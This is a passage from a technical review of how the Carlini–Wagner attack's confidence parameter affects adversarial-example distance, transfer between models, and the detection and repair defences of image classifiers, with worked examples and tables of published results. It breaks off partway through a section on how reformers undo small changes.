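# Confidence levels in adversarial attacks: resistance to repair, ease of detection, and how defences should be tested

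## Background: adversarial examples and the two ways to stop them

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered, usually by very little, so that a machine-learning model gets it wrong while a person would still get it right. Images are the best-studied case. If someone shifts the pixel values in a photograph of a truck by amounts too small to notice, an image classifier (a program that sorts images into a fixed list of classes) may label it a frog. Two research groups independently found effective ways of making such inputs in 2013, according to a survey of attacks on machine learning by NIST (2025), the US standards institute. Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026) note in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* that neural networks remain far less robust than human vision after a decade of work. Zhang, Peetathawatchai and colleagues (2026) showed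 in *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* that altered images still fool leading vision-language models.

A defender who does not want to retrain the classifier can refuse a suspicious image or try to repair it. In 2017 two papers argued that an attack becomes easier to detect as the attacker makes the classifier more confident in its wrong answer. One of them also argued that the image becomes harder to repair.

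### Logits, probabilities and margins

The last layer of a classifier produces one raw score for each class. These scores are the logits. They can take any value, including negative ones, and the softmax function turns them into probabilities. In the notation of Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, Z(x)ᵢ is the logit that image x receives for class i, and the probability of that class is

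F(x)ᵢ = exp(Z(x)ᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(Z(x)ⱼ)

where the sum runs over all the classes. The results lie between 0 and 1 and add up to 1, and the classifier reports the class with the largest.

Suppose three classes have logits of 5, 3 and 1. Softmax takes their exponentials, about 148.4, 20.1 and 2.7, and divides each by the total to give probabilities of 0.867, 0.117 and 0.016. The margin is the top class's logit minus the runner-up's, here 5 − 3 = 2. Adding the same number to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged, because softmax depends only on the differences between logits. The ratio between the top two probabilities is e raised to the margin, so a margin of 2 makes the top class about 7.4 times as probable as the runner-up.

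At large margins, the probabilities stop being informative. A margin of 10 makes the top class about 22,000 times as probable as the runner-up, and a margin of 20 about 485 million times, but on a ten-class problem the top probability rounds to 1.00 in both cases. The two cases remain distinct in the logits. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, Carlini and Wagner (2017) also give a practical reason to prefer logits. Probabilities vary over several orders of magnitude during an attack, while logits usually vary over only one, and an attack that balances two goals needs quantities that stay on a steady scale.

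### What counts as an adversarial example, and how far away it is

Let x be an image that the classifier gets right. An adversarial example is a second image, x′, that is close to x but that the classifier assigns to a different class. In a targeted attack, the attacker picks the wrong class in advance, such as "frog" for an image of a truck. In an untargeted attack, any wrong class will do. Meng and Chen (2017), in *MagNet*, add the condition that x′ must not be a naturally occurring image, because otherwise every ordinary mistake of an imperfect classifier would count as an attack.

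Untargeted attacks succeed more easily than targeted ones, need smaller changes and transfer better, meaning that an example made on one model is more likely to fool another. Meng and Chen therefore tested their defence against untargeted attacks, which are harder to defend against. Carlini and Wagner used targeted attacks in both of their papers, so the two groups' success rates are not directly comparable.

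"Close" needs a measure. With pixel values scaled to run from 0 to 1, write δ for the list of changes x′ − x. Three norms, or ways of boiling that list down to one number, matter here:

- L1 adds up the sizes of all the changes: Σ|δᵢ|.
- L2 is the ordinary Euclidean distance: the square root of Σδᵢ².
- L∞ is the largest change to any single pixel value: max|δᵢ|.

The L1, L2 and L∞ norms can rank the same two changes in different orders. In a greyscale image of 784 pixels, changing one pixel by 0.5 gives a distance of 0.5 under all three norms. Changing every pixel by 0.01 gives a distance of 7.84 under L1, 0.28 under L2 and 0.01 under L∞. The second change is larger than the first under L1 but smaller under L2 and L∞. Calling one change larger therefore means little without naming the norm, and an attack that keeps one norm small can let another grow. The elastic-net attack, introduced in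 *EAD* by Chen, Sharma and colleagues (2017), therefore penalises both L1 and L2 distance. Carlini and Wagner concede that none of these norms perfectly measures what a person would notice.

Most of the relevant experiments use two collections of small images, MNIST and CIFAR-10. MNIST contains greyscale images of handwritten digits, each 28 by 28 pixels. LeCun, Cortes and Burges, in *The MNIST Database*, provide 60,000 for training and 10,000 for testing. CIFAR-10 contains 60,000 colour images, each 32 by 32 pixels, in ten classes such as airplane, cat, frog and truck. Krizhevsky, in *The CIFAR-10 dataset*, sets aside 10,000 of them for testing. An MNIST image is a list of 784 numbers, while a CIFAR-10 image is a list of 3,072 because each pixel has three colour values.

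MNIST is easier to classify than CIFAR-10. The networks that Carlini and Wagner used in 2017 classified 99.4% of MNIST digits correctly, compared with 91.5% of CIFAR-10 images. MNIST is also easier to defend. Some of the ten detection methods they attacked forced them to make slightly larger changes to MNIST images, but none forced visible changes to CIFAR-10 images. They warned against judging a defence on MNIST alone, and results that hold only on MNIST deserve some suspicion.

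### Detectors and reformers

A detector rejects inputs that it judges to be adversarial. This is useful only where the system has something safe to do instead of answering. *Feature Squeezing* (Xu, Evans and Qi, 2017) gives the example of an autonomous drone that returns to base. A reformer alters an input before classification to undo an adversarial change, and when this works the system still produces an answer.

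Detection and repair can use the same technique. Xu and colleagues simplify an image, by reducing its colour depth or smoothing it, and compare the classifier's output before and after. A clean image should get much the same output both times. If the outputs differ by more than a set amount, the system rejects the image. Simplifying an adversarial image may also restore the correct class, so a defender could use the new output as a repair instead of rejecting the image.

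Most detectors compute a score for how suspicious an image looks and reject everything above a threshold. Lowering the threshold catches more attacks but also rejects more clean images. *Deflecting Adversarial Attacks* (2020) defines the false positive rate as the proportion of clean images that the detector flags. At a rate of 5%, the detector rejects 500 of every 10,000 clean images, compared with 10 at a rate of 0.1%.

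The detector's threshold is set on clean images mainly because those are what the defender has. Nobody can collect a fair sample of attacks that do not exist yet, and a detector tuned to known attacks depends on their peculiarities. Meng and Chen point to an earlier detector trained on adversarial examples, which flagged many clean images when trained on slight changes and missed slight changes when trained on heavy ones. They instead choose a tolerable false positive rate, such as 0.1%, and use a held-out set of clean images to find a threshold that respects it.

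This fixes the detector's false positive rate in advance, but not its detection rate, which can differ from one kind of attack to another even at the same threshold.

A detection rate means little without its false positive rate. When Carlini and Wagner tested two detectors on CIFAR-10, catching 70% of attacks meant rejecting 40% of clean images, which they counted as a failure. One remedy is to compare results at a set false positive rate. *Evading Adversarial Example Detection Defenses with Orthogonal Projected Gradient Descent* (2021) does this with SR@N, the share of targeted attacks that succeed when the detector wrongly flags N% of clean images.

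### Scoring a defence

A defence with a detector and a reformer can stop an attack by either rejecting the adversarial example or classifying it correctly. The standard score, defence accuracy, is the share of adversarial examples stopped in either way. The attack success rate is the remaining share, which gets past the detector and is still misclassified. Lu, Chen and colleagues (2018) use the two measures this way in *On the Limitation of MagNet Defense against L1-based Adversarial Examples*.

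Say an attacker submits 100 adversarial examples. The detector rejects 60, the reformer alters the remaining 40, and the classifier then gets 25 of those 40 right. Defence accuracy is 85%, and the attack success rate is 15%.

A detector that rejected every image would reach a defence accuracy of 100% and be useless, which is another reason to report the false positive rate alongside it. The combined figure also doesn't show how much the detector and the reformer each contributed. In the example, the reformer repaired 25 of the 40 images that reached it, or 62.5%, which can't be worked out from the 85% alone. The separate figures matter more than the total when the claim is that repair gets worse while detection gets better.

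### What the attacker knows

Defence accuracy also depends on the attacker. The experiments here mostly give the attacker full access to the classifier and vary only what the attacker knows about the defence around it. There are three levels of this knowledge, and several sets of names for them.

| What the attacker knows about the defence | Carlini and Wagner | Meng and Chen |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing, not even that it exists (an oblivious attack) | zero knowledge | blackbox |
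| How it works, but not its trained parameters | limited knowledge | graybox |
| Everything, parameters included | perfect knowledge | whitebox |

The rows match only roughly. Meng and Chen define their blackbox attacker as one who does not know the defence's parameters, though the attacks they ran in that setting ignored the defence entirely. Their graybox attacker may know the exact training images, which Carlini and Wagner's limited-knowledge attacker does not. The term "black-box" is more misleading than these differences, and "oblivious" is safer. NIST uses "black-box" for an attacker with little or no knowledge of the whole machine-learning system, whereas Meng and Chen's blackbox attacker knows every parameter of the classifier and lacks only knowledge of the defence.

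An oblivious attacker makes adversarial examples on the undefended classifier and hopes that they also fool the defended one. An adaptive attacker, as in the second and third rows, designs the attack with the defence in mind. The oblivious attack is the minimum test. A defence that fails it needs little further testing, but passing it is almost no evidence that a defence would stop an attacker who knows more. NIST describes a history of researchers publishing defences after testing them against weak attackers, and stronger attacks later breaking them.

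### The claim

The Carlini–Wagner attack of 2016 has a setting called the confidence parameter, written κ, which is the margin by which the attack tries to make the wrong class win. At κ = 0 the wrong class needs only to edge ahead. At κ = 40 it should lead by 40 logits. Despite the name, κ is not a probability. The argument about it rests on three premises:

1. A higher κ means a greater distance between the adversarial example and the original image.
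2. The greater the distance, the less able a reformer is to repair the image.
3. The greater the distance, the more easily a detector recognises it.

The conclusion is that raising κ makes an adversarial example harder to correct but easier to detect. If so, a defender who uses both correction and detection is well protected, because the attacker can evade one only by being caught by the other.

Lu, Issaranon and Forsyth made the detection half of the argument first, in *SafetyNet* (April 2017), where they reported a "trade-off between classification confidence and detection easiness". They measured confidence by dividing the second-highest probability by the highest, rather than by κ. That ratio is e raised to minus the margin, so this amounts to measuring the margin. They explained the effect by unusual patterns of activity inside the network, not by distance as such. Meng and Chen made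 the full argument in May 2017, using κ itself and distance as the link between the premises.

That link is loose because the distance in the first premise is between the altered image and the original, which a detector never has. A detector can only measure how far an image departs from clean images in general. Meng and Chen connect the two distances by assuming that clean images occupy a thin region of the space of all possible images, and that a high-confidence adversarial example lies far outside it. The third premise therefore requires a change that is large and also shows up in whatever the particular detector measures.

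## The confidence parameter and the distance it costs

The argument's first premise is that a higher κ means a greater distance, which is partly true by definition. The Carlini–Wagner attack looks for the smallest change to an image that gives the wrong class a lead of at least κ logits. Any change that gives a lead of at least 20 also gives a lead of at least 10, so the smallest change for κ = 20 can't be smaller than the smallest for κ = 10. How much larger it is depends on the classifier, the image and the norm.

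### The attack objective

Carlini and Wagner start from the definition of a targeted adversarial example. Given an image x and a target class t, they want the change δ that solves

minimise D(x, x + δ) subject to C(x + δ) = t and x + δ ∈ [0, 1]ⁿ

where D is a distance, C is the class that the classifier reports, and n is the number of pixel values. The last condition keeps every pixel value within its legal range.

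The condition C(x + δ) = t is hard for an optimiser to use, because an image either meets it or doesn't, and a near miss gives no hint of which way to go. Carlini and Wagner therefore replace it with a function f that is zero or negative exactly when the classifier reports t. They add f to the distance with a weight c, which for L2 distance gives

minimise ‖δ‖₂² + c · f(x + δ) subject to x + δ ∈ [0, 1]ⁿ

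Gradient descent can minimise this objective by repeatedly taking a small step in the direction that reduces it most. The first term pulls the image back towards the original, and the second pushes it towards the wrong class.

They compared seven versions of f. Two of these subtracted the target class's score from the highest score among the other classes, one using probabilities and the other logits. On MNIST, with randomly chosen target classes, the probability version succeeded on 44% of images and the logit version on all of them. The target class's probability is almost flat near a clean image, so the optimiser needs a very large c to start moving. For one of the losses built on probabilities, the average slope was 2⁻²⁰ at the clean image and 2⁻¹ at the nearest adversarial example. A value of c large enough for the start of the search was about a million times too large by the end.

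The final version uses logits and adds the confidence parameter:

f(x′) = max( maxᵢ≠ₜ Z(x′)ᵢ − Z(x′)ₜ , −κ )

The inner maximum picks out the strongest class other than the target. Subtracting the target's logit gives a number that is positive while the target is behind, zero when the two are level, and negative once the target leads. The outer maximum stops that number from falling below −κ. An example with made-up logits shows the effect:

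| Strongest other class | Target class | Difference | f when κ = 0 | f when κ = 14 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 3 | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| 7 | 7 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 6 | 11 | −5 | 0 | −5 |
| 4 | 18 | −14 | 0 | −14 |
| 3 | 23 | −20 | 0 | −14 |

With κ = 0, the loss stops falling once the target class's score matches the highest score among the other classes. With κ = 14, it keeps falling until the target leads by 14, and a larger lead doesn't reduce it further. Beyond that point, only the distance term still affects the image, pulling it back toward the original, so the finished example should have a lead close to κ.

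For untargeted attacks, Chen and colleagues reverse the formula. They subtract the strongest wrong class's logit from the correct class's logit, and again keep the result from falling below −κ.

Wiyatno, Xu and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning*, interpret κ as the minimum robustness the attacker will accept. At κ = 0 the example is right at the boundary between two classes, so any further small change may restore the correct answer. Saving the image can be enough, because a stored image allows only 256 levels for each pixel value and the attacker has to round the optimiser's output. Carlini and Wagner found that rounding slightly weakened their examples, and where necessary they searched neighbouring pixel values to correct this. They used κ = 0 for their main results and raised it as far as 40 to test transfer between models.

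Choosing the weight c takes a separate search. If c is too small, the distance term outweighs the classification term and the image never changes class. If c is too large, the first steps move towards the wrong class without limiting distance, and the search ends further from the original image than necessary. On MNIST the attack rarely succeeded with c below 0.1, while with c above 1 it always succeeded but made larger changes. Carlini and Wagner found that the smallest c that works is usually close to the best, giving a distance within 5% of the best on 70% of images and within 30% on 98%. They find it by binary search, lowering c after a success and raising it after a failure. When comparing versions of f, they ran 20 rounds of this search with 10,000 optimisation steps in each.

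Carlini and Wagner remove the remaining condition, that pixel values stay between 0 and 1, with a change of variable. They write each pixel value as ½(tanh(w) + 1), which lies between 0 and 1 for any w, and optimise over w without constraints.

### Why κ is not a probability

The confidence parameter κ is a margin between logits, though its name suggests a percentage and some descriptions encourage that reading. Sharma and Chen (2018), in *Bypassing Feature Squeezing by Increasing Adversary Strength*, describe κ in words as a margin between predicted probabilities, but their formula uses logits. They raise κ to 70, which would be impossible for a margin between probabilities because it could never exceed 1.

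If there are only two classes and the wrong one leads by κ logits, its probability is 1 / (1 + e^(−κ)). This is 0.5 at κ = 0, 0.993 at κ = 5, and about 1 − 2 × 10⁻⁹ at κ = 20.

With more than two classes, κ doesn't determine the wrong class's probability. The lead is measured only against the runner-up, but the probability also depends on how far behind the other classes are. In a ten-class problem with a lead of 5, the wrong class has a probability of 0.993 if the other eight classes are far behind, and 0.943 if all nine rivals are level with one another. With a lead of 0, the probabilities in these two cases are 0.5 and 0.1.

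### The distance in a linear model

A linear model gives a simple formula for how much distance κ adds. Suppose the lead of the wrong class over the correct one is a linear function of the image, w · x′ + b, where w has one weight for each pixel value. On the clean image the wrong class is behind by m logits, called the clean margin, so its lead is −m. A change δ raises the lead by w · δ. Among changes of L2 size d, the one in the direction of w raises the lead most, by ‖w‖₂ · d. Let g = ‖w‖₂, the number of logits gained per unit of L2 distance in that direction.

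The attack first has to make up the m logits by which the wrong class trails, and then gain κ more. This requires gd = m + κ, so the smallest distance is

d = (m + κ) / g

With a clean margin of 6 and a gain of 10 logits per unit of distance, the distance is 6/10 = 0.6 at κ = 0, 20/10 = 2.0 at κ = 14 and 24/10 = 2.4 at κ = 18. Each extra logit adds 0.1. The distance rises linearly with κ but not in proportion to it, because the attack has to overcome the clean margin whatever κ is. Doubling κ from 9 to 18 raises the distance from 1.5 to 2.4, an increase of 60%.

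The textbook *Mathematical theory of deep learning* (2024) gives a formula of the same form for linear classifiers, (ε + |w · x|) / ‖w‖. Its ε is a small overshoot that moves the point just past the boundary, and κ amounts to a large overshoot. For deep networks, *Improving DNN Robustness to Adversarial Attacks using Jacobian Regularization* (2018) derives an approximate version, in which the distance to the boundary is the gap between two logits divided by how steeply that gap changes at the image. In a network, g is therefore a local slope, which can differ between images and change as the attack moves away from the original image.

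The linear model also shows what the search for c does. At distance d along the best direction, the objective is d² + c(m − gd) until the lead reaches κ. This is smallest at d = cg/2, so the image reaches a lead of κ only if c is at least 2(m + κ)/g². In the example, that threshold is 0.12 at κ = 0 and 0.4 at κ = 14. If c is 0.2 and κ is 14, the objective is smallest at a distance of 1.0, where the lead is only 4 logits. The classifier gets the image wrong, but with far less confidence than the attacker specified. To guarantee a lead of at least κ, the binary search has to count an attempt as a success only when the lead reaches κ.

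Real classifiers are not linear, but Carlini and Wagner have some evidence that they are nearly linear along the straight line from a clean image to its adversarial example. They attacked the first 1,000 test images of MNIST and of CIFAR-10 and recorded the target class's logit along each line. The logit's correlation with position on the line was above 0.9.

This supports the model only loosely. A correlation above 0.9 is compatible with considerable curvature, since even a quantity that grows with the square of the distance has a correlation of 0.97 with it. The measurement covers only the target's logit, but the lead also depends on how the strongest rival's logit changes. The measurement also stops at the adversarial example, and Carlini and Wagner made theirs at κ = 0 unless they were testing transfer. The straight line is therefore best supported close to the class boundary and has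 much less support at a κ of 40 or 70.

### Fixing the margin or fixing the distance

In many attacks, the attacker instead chooses a distance budget, ε, and looks for the change within that budget that increases the classifier's error most. *AttackBench* (Cinà, Rony and colleagues, 2024), which compares more than 100 attack implementations, calls these fixed-budget attacks and contrasts them with minimum-norm attacks, which look for the smallest change that causes a misclassification. It describes a built-in trade-off between making the error more confident and keeping the change small.

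The term "maximum-confidence" can be misleading, because *Fast Minimum-norm Adversarial Attacks through Adaptive Norm Constraints* (2021) uses it for attacks that have a fixed distance budget and no κ. These attacks find the most confident error within a given distance, whereas the Carlini–Wagner attack finds the smallest distance at which a given confidence can be reached.

For a single image in the linear model, an attacker can get the same result by setting either κ or ε. With m = 6 and g = 10, setting κ = 4 gives a distance of 1.0, and setting ε = 1.0 gives a lead of 4. The results differ for a second image with the same g but a clean margin of 10. Setting κ = 4 gives this image a lead of 4 at a distance of 1.4, while setting ε = 1.0 gives it a lead of 0 at a distance of 1.0.

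Examples made at one κ therefore vary in distance, and examples made at one ε vary in margin. A defence's result at some ε can't stand in for its result at some κ, even if the average distances match. Sharma and Chen strengthened the Carlini–Wagner and elastic-net attacks by raising κ. For an iterative gradient attack, which has no κ, they raised the L∞ budget, starting from 0.3 on MNIST and 0.008 on CIFAR-10.

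### Why κ does not carry over between networks

Logits have no fixed unit. Multiplying all of a classifier's logits by 100 leaves its predicted class for each image unchanged but makes every margin 100 times larger, so a κ of 20 that was hard to reach before becomes trivial to reach.

This happened in practice with defensive distillation, a defence that Carlini and Wagner broke in their 2016 paper. The defender trains the network with its logits divided by a constant T, the temperature, before the softmax. The division flattens the probabilities, so the network learns to produce logits about T times larger to compensate. The logits stay large when the defender removes the division to put the network to use. Carlini and Wagner found that the L1 norm of an image's logits averaged 5.8 for the ordinary network and 482 for one distilled at a temperature of 100. A κ of 40 is about seven times the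 first figure and less than a tenth of the second.

In the linear model, multiplying the logits by 100 raises m from 6 to 600 and g from 10 to 1,000. At κ = 0 the distance is still 0.6, because the two factors of 100 cancel. At κ = 14 the distance is 614/1,000, or 0.614, compared with 2.0 on the original network. To reach a distance of 2.0 on the rescaled network, the attacker would have to set κ to 1,400.

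The measured distances at κ = 0 are reasonably consistent with this. The logits grew about 83-fold, but Carlini and Wagner's average L2 distance for a random target class rose only from 1.76 to 2.2 on MNIST and from 0.33 to 0.60 on CIFAR-10. On MNIST, they found almost no correlation (−0.05) between temperature and distance for temperatures from 1 to 100.

The formula suggests that κ relative to the clean margin m is a fairer measure than κ alone. Dividing the distance at κ by the distance at κ = 0 gives 1 + κ/m, and rescaling does not change κ/m. *Reliable evaluation of adversarial robustness with an ensemble of diverse parameter-free attacks* (2020) addresses the same problem with a scale-invariant loss, which divides the gap between the correct class and its strongest rival by the gap between the largest and third-largest logits. For logits of 9, 3 and 1, where the first class is correct,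 the ratio is 6/8 = 0.75, the same as for logits of 900, 300 and 100.

The experiments on κ, however, use raw logits. Lu and colleagues, for example, tried values from 0 to 40 on MNIST and from 0 to 100 on CIFAR-10. Because the two datasets have different classifiers, an attack at κ = 100 on CIFAR-10 isn't necessarily two and a half times as strong as one at κ = 40 on MNIST.

### Measured distances

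Sharma and Chen published the distances that go with each κ, as part of a study showing that attacks with a higher κ get past feature squeezing. They attacked 100 randomly chosen test images from each dataset, using existing networks. Their distances are averages over "successful" examples. This must mean examples that fooled the undefended classifier, because they give a distance even where none got past the defence. The untargeted Carlini–Wagner attack produced these L2 distances:

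| Dataset | κ | L2 distance | Added distance per added logit |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 10 | 1.96 | |
| MNIST | 20 | 2.47 | 0.051 |
| MNIST | 30 | 3.02 | 0.055 |
| MNIST | 40 | 3.59 | 0.057 |
| CIFAR-10 | 10 | 0.27 | |
| CIFAR-10 | 30 | 0.71 | 0.022 |
| CIFAR-10 | 50 | 1.42 | 0.035 |
| CIFAR-10 | 70 | 2.83 | 0.071 |

Spreading the largest MNIST distance evenly over the image would change every pixel by 0.13, or about 33 of the 255 steps between black and white. The largest CIFAR-10 distance, spread the same way, would change every value by 0.05, or 13 steps.

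On MNIST the linear model fits well over this range. Each extra logit of confidence adds between 0.051 and 0.057 to the distance, and this increment grows by only about 12% from the first interval to the last. Extending the line back to κ = 0 gives a distance of about 1.45. Carlini and Wagner measured 1.36 at κ = 0 on a different MNIST network, when they attacked whichever wrong class was easiest to reach.

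The model does not fit CIFAR-10, where each extra logit of confidence adds more than three times as much distance between 50 and 70 as between 10 and 30. Raising the confidence from 10 to 40 on MNIST less than doubles the distance, whereas raising it from 10 to 70 on CIFAR-10 multiplies the distance by ten.

Distance on MNIST may appear to grow linearly with κ only because the range stops at 40. Chen and colleagues went up to κ = 60 on another MNIST network. Most of their distances at high κ are hard to use, because they average only the examples that transferred to a second network. At κ = 0, where only 1.1% transferred, the average distance was 1.03, compared with 1.97 for all the successful attacks on the first network. But from κ = 35 upwards, every image had at least one target class for which the example transferred, so their figures for the easiest target include every image. Those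 distances rise from 3.01 at κ = 35 to 4.70 at κ = 60, and the distance added per logit rises from 0.049 at the start of that range to 0.084 at the end.

Several things could make the curve bend upwards. The slope g may fall as the image moves away from the original, so that the same step gains fewer logits. Once the most useful pixels reach 0 or 1, the attack also has to use pixels that gain less per unit of change. The lead also has to hold over every other class, so after lowering one rival's logit, the attack may have to lower another's. Sharma and Chen's figures don't separate these causes.

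Part of the bend comes from the optimiser. The elastic-net attack increases L2 distance somewhat to reduce L1 distance, so the Carlini–Wagner attack should always have the smaller L2 distance if both find the best solution. At κ = 70 on CIFAR-10 it has the larger one, 2.83 against 2.67, and the same reversal appears in both of Sharma and Chen's targeted versions. The Carlini–Wagner attack therefore failed to find closer examples at that level, and its distances there overstate the distance that κ requires. This doesn't explain the whole bend, because the L2 distance added per logit also more than doubles for the elastic-net attack, from 0.025 between κ = 10 and 30 to 0.056 between 50 and 70.

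Cinà and colleagues give another reason to treat the published distances as upper limits. They compared how well attacks find the smallest change that causes any misclassification. The Carlini–Wagner attack wasn't among the five best L2 attacks on CIFAR-10, although they had cut its usual number of steps to fit a common budget. At very high κ the attack may find no adversarial example, and Chen and colleagues warn that the optimiser can then fail to minimise the loss.

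Targeted attacks need a larger distance at every κ. On MNIST at κ = 10, the average L2 distance was 1.96 for any wrong class, 2.75 for the next digit up and 3.21 for the class that the network considered least likely. The linear model explains part of this, since the least likely class starts further behind and so has a larger m. The model would then predict that each extra logit adds the same distance whatever the target, but it adds more for the least likely class, at least 0.077. An untargeted attack can pick a class that starts close behind and needs little distance per extra logit.

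### The same κ with less L1 distance

So far distance has meant L2 distance, but how many logits a given change buys depends on the norm. Imagine an image with only two pixels, where the wrong class gains 8 logits per unit of change in the first and 6 in the second. The clean margin is 6 and κ is 2, so the attack needs 8 logits in total. Three changes that achieve this are:

| Change to the two pixels | L1 | L2 | L∞ |
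|---|---|---|---|
| 1.00 and 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 0.64 and 0.48 | 1.12 | 0.80 | 0.64 |
| 0.57 and 0.57 | 1.14 | 0.81 | 0.57 |

Each row minimises the distance under one norm. Changing only the pixel that affects the lead more minimises L1 distance, splitting the change in proportion to the weights minimises L2, and changing both pixels equally minimises L∞. The lead is exactly 2 logits in every row.

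*Adversarial Vulnerability of Randomized Ensembles* (2022) proves that, for a linear classifier, the shortest distance to the decision boundary equals the margin divided by a measure of the weights that depends on the norm. This measure is the largest absolute weight for L1 distance, the Euclidean length of the weight vector for L2, and the sum of the absolute weights for L∞. In the example, these are 8, 10 and 14. The formula (m + κ)/g therefore holds for all three norms, with g equal to the measure for that norm.

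The elastic-net attack uses this freedom. Chen and colleagues keep the Carlini–Wagner loss f, including κ, and add an L1 term with a weight β:

minimise c · f(x′) + β‖x′ − x‖₁ + ‖x′ − x‖₂² subject to x′ ∈ [0, 1]ⁿ

Setting β to 0 gives back the Carlini–Wagner attack. A larger β shifts the search towards changes that involve fewer pixels.

The L1 term needs a different optimiser. When Chen and colleagues kept the tanh substitution, raising β hardly affected the result, so they switched to a method that applies a shrinkage step after every gradient step. This step resets a pixel to its original value if the two differ by β or less. Otherwise, it moves the pixel towards the original by β and keeps it between 0 and 1. With β at 0.01, a change of 0.004 disappears and a change of 0.30 becomes 0.29. Lu and colleagues describe the result as a Carlini–Wagner attack without the unnecessary changes to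 insignificant pixels.

On MNIST at κ = 0, with random target classes, raising β from 0 to 0.01 cut the average L1 distance from 22.6 to 13.6 but raised the L2 distance from 1.95 to 2.40 and the L∞ distance from 0.51 to 0.85. With the tanh substitution, the same increase in β left the L1 distance at about 22.

Sharma and Chen compare the two attacks at equal κ, using a β of 0.01 on MNIST and 0.001 on CIFAR-10. The untargeted results are:

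| Dataset and κ | Attack | L1 | L2 | L∞ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, κ = 10 | Carlini–Wagner | 21.1 | 1.96 | 0.57 |
| MNIST, κ = 10 | Elastic-net | 11.4 | 2.29 | 0.88 |
| MNIST, κ = 30 | Carlini–Wagner | 34.3 | 3.02 | 0.75 |
| MNIST, κ = 30 | Elastic-net | 20.2 | 3.26 | 0.96 |
| CIFAR-10, κ = 10 | Carlini–Wagner | 10.5 | 0.27 | 0.033 |
| CIFAR-10, κ = 10 | Elastic-net | 6.4 | 0.38 | 0.079 |
| CIFAR-10, κ = 50 | Carlini–Wagner | 59.3 | 1.42 | 0.130 |
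| CIFAR-10, κ = 50 | Elastic-net | 42.4 | 1.55 | 0.206 |

At κ = 10 on MNIST, the elastic-net attack needs 46% less L1 distance than the Carlini–Wagner attack for the same confidence margin, but changes its most altered pixel by 55% more. An L∞ distance of 0.96 at κ = 30 means that at least one pixel in a typical image has changed almost completely from black to white or from white to black.

For either attack on its own, the first premise holds in all three norms. The guarantee covers only the quantity that an attack minimises, but in Sharma and Chen's results the L1, L2 and L∞ distances all rise with every increase in κ. The premise fails when the two attacks are compared. On MNIST, elastic-net examples at κ = 30 are slightly closer to their originals in L1 than Carlini–Wagner examples at κ = 10 (20.2 against 21.1), but much further away in L2 (3.26 against 1.96). Anyone who relies on distance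 to detect high-confidence attacks would rank these two sets in opposite orders under L1 and L2.

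## Why high-confidence examples are harder to repel

The argument's second premise is that the further an attack has moved an image, the less able a reformer is to repair it. This rests on the more general idea that an example with a large margin can lose part of that margin and still fool the classifier, whatever caused the loss. A reformer reduces the margin by altering the image. Switching to a different classifier has a similar effect without changing the image, so transfer is the simplest test of the idea.

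### Changing the model

Carlini and Wagner trained two MNIST networks, each on half of the training images. They made adversarial examples on one network at confidence levels (κ) from 0 to 40 and tested them on the other. The share that transferred rose roughly linearly up to κ = 20, then levelled off near 100%. We would expect this if each image's example started to transfer at its own threshold κ, and these thresholds were spread fairly evenly between 0 and 20.

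When Carlini and Wagner trained the second network with defensive distillation, transfer reached 100% only at κ = 40. The attack ran on the ordinary network, so κ is measured in that network's logits and isn't distorted by the distilled network's much larger logits. Distillation made transfer harder, but doubling κ from 20 to 40 overcame it. On the MNIST network that Sharma and Chen attacked, the same increase in κ raised the L2 distance by 45%. Carlini and Wagner recommend testing any defence by making high-confidence examples on an undefended network and showing that they fail on the defended one.

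In *TREND*, Ravikumar, Kodge and colleagues (2020) ran a larger test on CIFAR-10. For each network design, they trained ten copies from different random starting points, attacked each copy, and tested the resulting adversarial examples on the other nine. They did this with two training algorithms, stochastic gradient descent (SGD) and Adam. The last column compares the average L2 distance at κ = 30 with that at κ = 0.

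| Network and training algorithm | Transfer at κ = 0 | Transfer at κ = 30 | Increase in distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet18, SGD | 3.9% | 82.9% | 5.6 times |
| VGG11, SGD | 6.3% | 95.1% | 3.9 times |
| VGG11 with batch normalisation, SGD | 3.4% | 86.8% | 4.4 times |
| ResNet18, Adam | 3.1% | 25.1% | 1.9 times |
| VGG11, Adam | 1.9% | 5.9% | 1.6 times |
| VGG11 with batch normalisation, Adam | 1.4% | 8.5% | 2.3 times |

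Examples made at κ = 0 almost never transfer. DeepFool, an attack that steps repeatedly towards the nearest class boundary and stops as soon as the class changes, also produced examples that rarely transferred (2% to 16% of the time). Ravikumar and colleagues explain that attacks which stop just past the boundary find changes tailored to one network.

Raising κ to 30 helps much less on the Adam-trained networks. The distances suggest that this is largely because κ is measured in logits, and 30 logits is smaller relative to these networks' clean margins. Ravikumar and colleagues instead attribute the difference to the training algorithm. Setting the factor by which distance increases equal to the linear model's 1 + κ/m gives ResNet18 a clean margin m of about 7 logits after SGD and 34 after Adam. A κ of 30 is therefore more than four times the clean margin after SGD, but slightly less than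 it after Adam.

Two of their other results fit this explanation. At κ = 30, examples from SGD-trained ResNet18 networks fooled Adam-trained ones 88% of the time, while only 15% transferred the other way, so the Adam-trained networks aren't hard to fool. Under projected gradient descent (PGD), an attack with a fixed distance budget and no κ, examples from Adam-trained ResNet18 networks transferred better than those from SGD-trained ones, 98% against 90%. But the explanation is incomplete, because examples from Adam-trained VGG networks still transferred less often under PGD. For VGG with batch normalisation, the rates were 49% after Adam and 83% after SGD.

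Examples made at κ = 30 also transferred less well on ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs, than on CIFAR-10. The κ of 20 that was enough on MNIST is therefore not a general threshold.

In *Measuring the Transferability of Adversarial Examples*, Petrov and Hospedales (2019) fixed κ at 50 and varied the maximum change allowed to each pixel value. They attacked ImageNet classifiers, then trimmed the finished examples to fit that cap. With a cap of 10 steps out of 255, examples made on one network had an average success rate of 48% across the seven classifiers tested, including the one attacked. The rate rose to 62% with a cap of 20 and 88% with a cap of 70. A high κ during the attack is therefore of limited use if a later step removes most of the change, as a reformer is meant to do.

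### How repair undoes a small change

The simplest reformers are standard image-processing operations. To reduce an image's colour depth to i bits, Xu and colleagues multiply each pixel value by 2ⁱ − 1, round the result to a whole number and divide by 2ⁱ − 1. With one bit, this turns every value below 0.5 into 0 and every value above 0.5 into 1. If an attack raises a black pixel from 0 to 0.3, rounding returns it to 0, but if the attack raises it to 0.6, rounding turns it white and makes the change larger.

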